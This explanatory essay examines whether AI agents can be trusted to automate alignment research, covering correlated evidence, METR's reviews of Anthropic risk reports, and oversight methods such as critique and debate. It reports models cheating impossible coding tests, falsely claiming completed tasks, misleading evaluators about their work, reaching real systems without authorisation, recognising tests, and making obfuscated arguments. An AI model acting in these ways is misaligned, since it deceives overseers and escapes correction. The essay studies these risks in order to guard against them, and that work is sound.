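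Later evidence is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their Claude Opus 4.8 agents misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. But ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, found behaviour that could mislead evaluators and users about the quality and completeness of its work. The tests used extreme situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in normal use.

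Bowkis and colleagues cite two 2026 figures from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Both figures come from coding tasks that were impossible to complete, so the only honest result was a report of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Both models now have successors. Real work contains fewer impossible tasks than these tests do, but research contains more than most work does, since some hypotheses are false and some methods can't succeed. The developers could also count the false claims easily because they knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, whereas someone who delegates an open research question doesn't know in advance whether it can be answered.

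### Ten papers and one assumption

People can reach a wrong conclusion even if every study they rely on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model is safe. To put numbers on it, suppose that a company starts with even odds and that each paper doubles the odds in favour of safety. If the papers are independent, the odds become

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

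and the probability that the model is safe is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. But suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption, such as the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour, so that they are all right or all wrong together. They then count as a single paper. The odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability is 67%. The table includes two cases in between, where the papers fall into independent groups and each group counts as one.

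| Independent groups among the ten papers | Probability that the model is safe | Probability that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |

The company may be fairly sure of the shared assumption. Suppose that after reading the papers it still sees a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing about safety. The probability that the model is safe is then

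0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.9%

A hundred more papers based on the same assumption could not raise this above 95%. One good study of the assumption itself might.

Papers can share errors because the same AI model wrote them, the same kind of reviewer approved them, or they use the same methods and concepts. Some of these connections are obvious, such as a shared measuring technique, but others don't show up even if someone compares every pair of papers. For example, three studies might each have an even chance of being flawed, with the third flawed exactly when the first two are both flawed or both sound. The flaws in any two of the studies look independent, but the chance that all three are flawed is one in four, twice what it would be if all three were independent.

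The connections between studies can also change. If fifty earlier studies depend on models being unable to do something, a new model that can do it may invalidate all fifty at once. Safety engineers have proposed drawing diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a diagram can include only the connections that someone has thought of. A company could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust the agent's choice, and choosing well is another fuzzy task.

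### Is safety research a special case?

Other fields have shared assumptions too, and many of these fields still do well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains the difference by sorting research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples | How well they judge it, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a precise measure improved | Much of the research that makes AI more capable | Most easily |
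| Normal science | Ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that someone can test, or whether the mathematics is correct | Biology, physics, mathematics | Well, on the whole |
| Conceptual research | Think about it | Philosophy, predictions about the distant future | Much less reliably |

Much alignment research is normal science. If someone claims that a training method makes a model more honest on a certain test, another group can repeat the experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing such work to AI. He worries more about conceptual research, where there is no experiment or proof to settle an argument. Deciding whether results from today's models apply to far more capable ones is probably an example, and an overall safety assessment requires this kind of judgment.

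Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* examines the difference in terms of the feedback researchers can get. Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to test whether it works, but a bad drug may kill someone. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but reveals less. Researchers in every field have to trade directness against safety, and Griffin suspects that alignment researchers have the worst options.

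If an AI system writes a document about company culture, it may be hard to say whether the document is any good, but over time its effects could show up in profits. Similarly, an idea for making models more capable eventually leads to better benchmark scores or it doesn't. These tests can be slow and expensive, but a failed one seldom does irreparable harm. The equivalent test of an alignment method for a superintelligent system would be to deploy the system and see whether disaster followed. Asking whether the research looks good to people is safer, but it is unreliable for the reasons above.

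Griffin argues that if better feedback lets AI automate capabilities research sooner, alignment research could fall behind even if its problems are solvable. He leaves open whether someone might still find alignment tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

Safety research may be less unusual than this suggests, because only its final goal is exceptionally hard to test. Reviewers can check whether a safety paper's statistics are correct, or whether a tool does what its makers claim, about as easily as in other fields. Other fields also have distant goals. Nobody can train an AI system by rewarding it each time it cures Alzheimer's disease, because each attempt would take years. Pure mathematicians can tell good work from bad without having any practical goal.

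Even "number-go-up" research on AI capabilities requires someone to judge which number should go up. AI companies have released models that did well on a popular benchmark but disappointed users. A company that wants AI to do excellent research of any kind therefore has to solve much of the same problem, and has commercial reasons to do so. It might succeed by training agents in good habits, such as checking their work and questioning their assumptions, and relying on those habits to carry over to questions nobody can grade.

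Other fields share the incentive to solve this problem, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI will never do useful safety research. It is less reassuring about the final assessment, because a drug company that trains its agents badly will probably find out in a clinical trial, where doctors are watching a few hundred patients. Carlsmith also takes comfort from the shared incentives, but adds that other fields may have less at stake and that their solutions may arrive too late to help.

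Jacob Pfau, who wrote the automated alignment paper with Bowkis, raised some of its concerns with Jan Leike. Pfau argued that people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this protection would be lost if one AI model did most of a field's research. Risky judgments also occur throughout the work, so reviewers can't isolate them. For example, an agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention.

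Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When they notice a repeated mistake, they can change the agents' instructions. This seems right for mistakes like the file name, and a shared model even helps here, because one new instruction corrects every copy. Changing the instructions doesn't help with mistakes that the people evaluating the results would also make.

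On the second point, Leike replied that most small judgments don't matter much, but he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. The choice of what to leave out of a graph can look as unimportant as the graph's colour until someone sees the missing data.

Pfau also worried that human examples will provide less guidance as models move beyond what people can do. Leike answered that a human-level AI researcher doesn't have to go far beyond people, so developers can collect training data from alignment researchers doing the same work. He would leave the question of how to go further to the automated researcher. Pfau replied that such a researcher's judgment may not stay at the human level for long. Experienced scientists develop a feeling for what will be productive, which they find hard to explain, and an agent that produces many papers' worth of work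 in a week could develop one much faster. People would then have to follow judgments they can't examine, or slow the agent down and lose much of the benefit. Neither Pfau nor Leike has evidence about how soon this would happen.

### Outsiders judge a safety assessment

AI companies already publish overall safety assessments, and outsiders have begun to review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as low, up from very low in February.

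In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

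The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Testing whether a model can do something is usually easier than testing how it will behave when it isn't being tested, so they relied on tests of capability. That is sensible, but it works only while models are too weak to do great harm, and even then it isn't certain to work. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

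Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The internal version also included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But when two organisations reach the same conclusion from one company's evidence, their assessments aren't independent.

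The report's structure also illustrates the aggregation problem. Four narrower claims support one of its central claims, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment assessment of the new ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and a study of how Anthropic trained the new models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

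Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means odds of 4 to 1 against and "somewhat unlikely" means 2 to 1. Starting from even odds, four independent lines of evidence would give 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 to 1 against, or a 1.5% chance of undetected misalignment. If the four lines overlapped completely, the chance would be 20%, the same as with the strongest line alone. The truth is presumably in between. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed problems with them, and it would have relied partly on the same kinds of assessment to do so. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

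METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data when it reviewed the August report. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In a separate review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

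Working with outsiders also helped Anthropic find a mistake of its own. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a faulty set-up connected them to the internet instead of keeping them in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI agents to search for test records in which this could have happened, scanned about 141,000 of them, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of records that the agents had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident.

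Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is useful evidence that the search works, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would have only a one in 16 chance of finding all four. A search that missed one in five would still have a 41% chance, so the result can't rule out a miss rate that high. It is also weak evidence about kinds of incidents that neither the staff nor Claude knew to look for.

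## Can AI assistance help people judge research they could not judge alone?

Reviewers who miss a flaw can often confirm it once someone points it out. Most scalable oversight methods therefore have an AI assistant search for flaws and a person check what it finds. They work best when the assistant can reduce a hard judgement to something the person can see directly. There is much less evidence that they work on questions where experts disagree.

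### Critique

Suppose an AI agent writes a program that identifies birds by their song. The agent reports that the program names the right species in 82% of 1,000 test recordings, compared with 70% for the best older program. The report is clear and the arithmetic is right, so a reviewer who spends an afternoon on it accepts the claim. But 400 of the test recordings come from longer recordings that the agent also used for training, so the program has learned the background noise in them as well as the birdsong.

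In critique, a second model reads the work and points out a specific flaw. It might write that test recording 17 and training recording 2,304 come from the same garden on the same morning, with the same dog barking in both. The reviewer would probably never have found this pair among thousands of files, but can listen to both in a minute and check for the dog. The reviewer doesn't have to take the claim on trust, and loses only a minute if it is wrong.

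Some criticisms are harder to check. Leike gives the example of a bug in a large program, where proving that the bug exists may take a complicated test case that could contain mistakes of its own. The reviewer then needs help to check the test case. Recursive reward modelling deals with this by training assistants in levels:

1. Developers train a system on tasks whose results people can judge reliably by themselves.
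2. That system helps people judge harder tasks, and developers use these assisted judgments to train a second system.
3. The second system helps people judge tasks that are harder still, and so on.

Applied to alignment research, level two would produce work with no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. Leike thinks this alone would help a lot. This standard is weaker than correctness, because a paper that meets it may still have a flaw that people couldn't confirm even with help.

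People also have to know which level a task belongs to, and Leike had no solution to this problem. If they treat a level-four task as a level-three task, they will trust unreliable assisted judgments. An AI system that recognises the mistake before they do could learn that people won't catch any misbehaviour on such tasks.

### Debate and decomposition

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite conclusions, and a judge decides which one wins. A debate about the birdsong program might go as follows:

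1. The defender argues that the program is better because it scores 82% and the older one 70%.
2. The opponent replies that 400 of the test recordings overlap with the training data.
3. The defender concedes the overlap but maintains that the program would have won without it.
4. The opponent answers that on the other 600 recordings both programs score 70%.

The judge now has to check only one number, the new program's accuracy on those 600 recordings. The program gets 420 of them right, or 70%, so the whole improvement came from the 400 overlapping recordings, all of which it got right. The judge can check this without reading the rest of the report or understanding how the program works.

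People already do this informally. An audience member at Leike's talk often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he can't follow, so he has learned to get two of them to argue with each other.

In decomposition, people split a question into parts that are easier to judge, as Ought did with the wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice. For the birdsong program, separate judges could check whether the test recordings are new, whether their species labels are correct, and whether they resemble the recordings users will make. Someone then has to combine the answers. Checking whether the recordings are new is easy once a judge knows what to look for, but experts may still disagree about whether they resemble users' recordings.

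### Testing the methods

To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers need tasks that are realistic and too hard for people to judge alone, but that still have known answers. Few tasks meet all three conditions. Leike recommends creating a known answer by planting a flaw:

1. Take a real piece of work, such as a chatbot's answer to a user.
2. Have a person or an AI model add a subtle flaw to a copy.
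3. Show each judge either the original or the flawed copy, but never both.
4. Give some of the judges an assistant, and compare how often each group finds the flaw.

Planting flaws in a copy of a piece of research makes the copy worse than the original, so nobody has to know how good the original is. But planted flaws can be unnatural. An assistant may detect that the text has been altered but fail to identify what is wrong with it, and a model may recognise flaws of the kind it would plant itself. Flaws planted by people may also be too easy to find.

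*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses naturally occurring flaws from papers that their authors withdrew. Critical errors were the most common reason for withdrawal, with 6,018 candidate cases, and the authors' comments serve as a rough answer key. This limits the data to errors that somebody eventually noticed.

Another kind of test, called sandwiching, gives non-experts an AI assistant and compares their verdicts with those of experts. The name refers to the assistant, whose ability at the task lies between that of the two groups. Sandwiching can show whether a method helps non-experts judge as well as experts, but not whether it would help experts with questions they get wrong themselves.

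The first results were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported that people given AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without critiques. According to Leike, people with critiques found more flaws in summaries written by an AI model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had planted a flaw.

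Early debate experiments often used reading comprehension questions about a long story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or a debate.

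These questions had correct answers, and a debater could often support one by quoting the story. The judges mainly lacked information that the debaters had. Experts who disagree about the value of a research programme may all have read the same papers, and no quotation will resolve their disagreement.

### AI help with real reviews

PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* describes a test in which an AI system gave working peer reviewers comments on their reviews. 27% of those who received comments revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those of a control group. Other experts, who didn't know which reviewers had received help, found the assisted reviews clearer and more informative. These ratings don't show that the reviewers' verdicts became more accurate.

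Most of the recent studies test AI reviewers on their own, so they show how good an assistant's criticism could be, but not how well people would use it.

The most impressive results come from tests on clinical trial papers. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read papers with planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to groups, and found about 27% of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tried 15 language models on the same papers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half.

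The models might have seen the old papers during training, so the team added 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the new trials. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, adds that the new papers contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones, and that two other AI models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key.

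The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Some of today's standards for clinical trials were also less common in 2008. These standards are unusually strict, so finding a departure from them is a fairly well-defined task.

The models also reported faults in 14–29% of cases where nobody had planted one. Suppose one paper in ten has a certain error, and an AI reviewer reports it in 96% of the papers that have it and 20% of those that don't. Only 35% of its reports would be right. The reviewer would be a poor judge on its own but very useful to a person checking its reports, since about one in three would identify a real error. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real faults. In unaltered papers, including some from leading medical journals, the models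 most often reported that the results didn't support the conclusions.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) looked at less standardised work. They divided the human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

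On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8, leaving more room for minor points. The AI reviewers still made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. Their mistakes came mainly from not knowing a subfield's customs, losing track of long papers and supplements, and exaggerating small problems.

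About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, which is useful in an assistant. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, even though the three AI models came from different companies. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore raise fewer distinct issues than its size suggests.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that if both reviewers of a paper see the same AI assessment, they may copy its mistakes and miss the flaws it misses. Giving the assessment to only one of them may work better. For example, if two independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw 40% of the time, both will miss it 16% of the time. If they instead rely entirely on one assistant that misses it 40% of the time, both will miss it 40% of the time, so the second reviewer doesn't help catch it.

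### Do editors prefer AI reviews?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole AI reviews with whole human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays experts to comment on papers before their authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who received these reviews and answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality.

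King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers in two versions, one with the human reviewers' guidelines and no other tools, and one with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones and, according to Times Higher Education, preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones.

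The editors' 87% matches 26 out of 30 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the judgments covered only ten pairs of reviews.

In a newsletter, Musgrave objects that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the papers, so they could tell which review looked better but not which reviewer had understood the paper. He also thinks the scoring rewarded thoroughness, while the best human reviewers concentrate on the few points that matter most. Another objection, that the judges may simply have liked the AI's style, has less force against the October 28 version of the study. For that version, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style in one test and checked the reviews' claims against the papers in another. Musgrave got some of his criticism by having Claude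 Opus 5.5 review the study, and he concedes that the quality of Claude's review supports the study's premise.

Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another in which editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

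The new study is good evidence that AI can give authors useful advice, but giving advice is a different task from deciding whether a paper is right. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington also didn't measure how much the papers improved after revision. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls such evidence a limited demonstration that AI reviews can improve papers, and thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust.

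### Sound and unsound research ideas

AI models do much worse when they have to give a verdict on a plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if proposed experiments would test their hypothesis. They started with 35,209 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed on how sound the work was, excluding those rated middling. A language model then reconstructed a proposal from each paper, leaving out the results, which produced 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

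Twelve models judged the proposals twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt to reject any that were not clearly strong.

| | Unsound proposals approved, standard | Sound proposals approved, standard | Unsound proposals approved, strict | Sound proposals approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
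| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on sound and on unsound proposals, was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

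The average model would be of little use to a laboratory for filtering proposals. If 10% of the laboratory's proposals were sound, only 12% of those the model approved under the standard prompt would be sound, and 17% under the strict prompt.

The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, which could have influenced their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Of these 327, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound and 65.3% of those that were unsound by the ICLR reviewers' scores. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

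GPT-5.4 could recognise gross errors. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was less sensitive to subtler flaws, which suggests that tests with planted flaws that are too obvious can make a model look much better than it is.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both have successors. Later models may do better, though most models also scored near chance on TASTE, the test of researchers' preferences between proposals. Ho and colleagues tested the models alone, so a model's specific objections might still help a person who checks them.

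### Where the help runs out

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says his group doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct labels. For example, if people can tell at a glance which of two jokes is funnier, a debate about the jokes is unlikely to make them more accurate.

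If he is right, these methods may still work on tasks that do reward reasoning, such as assessing a large body of safety evidence. But researchers have few reliable labels for such tasks, so they would find it hard to tell whether the methods were working. Leike suggests collecting examples of good research taste and training models on them. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions that require taste. That may be true, but a quick decision to pursue the wrong project can waste a year.

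Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on debate and decomposition for safety assessments. The first is that some parts of a divided question still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the behaviour of a new one. Experts may disagree about that just as they disagree about the whole assessment, and if the judge gets it wrong, the error affects every conclusion that depends on the experiment. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

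Their second objection is about combining the answers. In a deductive argument this is easy, because if every step is correct, so is the conclusion. In a safety assessment the answers are probabilities that are often connected, like those for the ten papers that rested on one assumption. Even if judges assessed every paper correctly, debating each one separately wouldn't reveal the connection. Judges also have to assess how the papers are connected, which may be the hardest part of the question.

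Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing how much evidence people have to combine. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could then read all of the new studies and would have fewer connections to keep track of. But if the original papers all made the same mistake, a condensed version that reproduced it would get a higher score than one that corrected it. They also suggest testing for this kind of problem by having one team ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while a second team tries to find them with AI assistance.

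Debate also fails if neither side can locate the flaw in an argument. Suppose the defender of the birdsong program gives a 1,000-step argument that it will work in rainforests where nobody has recorded. One step is wrong. The opponent has good reasons to doubt the conclusion but can't say which step is at fault. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, they have only a 2% chance of finding the bad one. The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent doubts, because some are correct.

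Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it is wrong but its opponent cannot locate the flaw. An agent that tries many arguments and keeps the most convincing may find one by accident. Critique is also vulnerable to such arguments, because the critic has to point to a specific flaw.

### Judging the process instead of the result

The methods described so far examine finished work. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith also considers evaluating the process that produces the work. People trust a calculator's answer to a long multiplication without checking it, because they understand how calculators work and have checked enough other answers. They could trust an AI researcher in a similar way if they understood how it reached its conclusions and had seen it reason well about many questions with known answers.

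For AI assistance to help people judge research they could not judge alone, an AI system that reasons well on questions people can check would also have to reason well on questions they can't. This is as hard to confirm as it is for any other skill trained on easier tasks. The system would also have to reason the same way whether or not it thought someone was testing it.

Tools that read a model's internal activity might help, but they would have to detect natural faults as well as planted ones. The detector tested on the small models that misled their judges could not do this.

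*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) proposes training AI agents to be truth-seeking, so that they try to reach accurate conclusions even when their reviewers would prefer different ones. For example, developers could ask agents to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, and reward them for accuracy, which doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion.

Such training needs many questions whose answers will be known fairly soon and that resemble the questions that matter. An agent might become excellent at predicting the results of next week's experiments but remain poor at deciding what a hundred experiments imply about a much more capable system. The agent also needs starting assumptions at least as good as those of human experts, and it has to keep its habits through long projects that nobody can check in detail.

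Researchers could test some of this with problems that people solved after the agent's training data ended, which Bowkis and colleagues recommend for testing oversight methods. They could choose cases where most experts were wrong before the solution, give the agent only the evidence available then, and see whether it agrees with those experts. An agent could fail this test without any wish to please its reviewers, because the evidence may not have been good enough. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether even though they wanted to know the truth about light.
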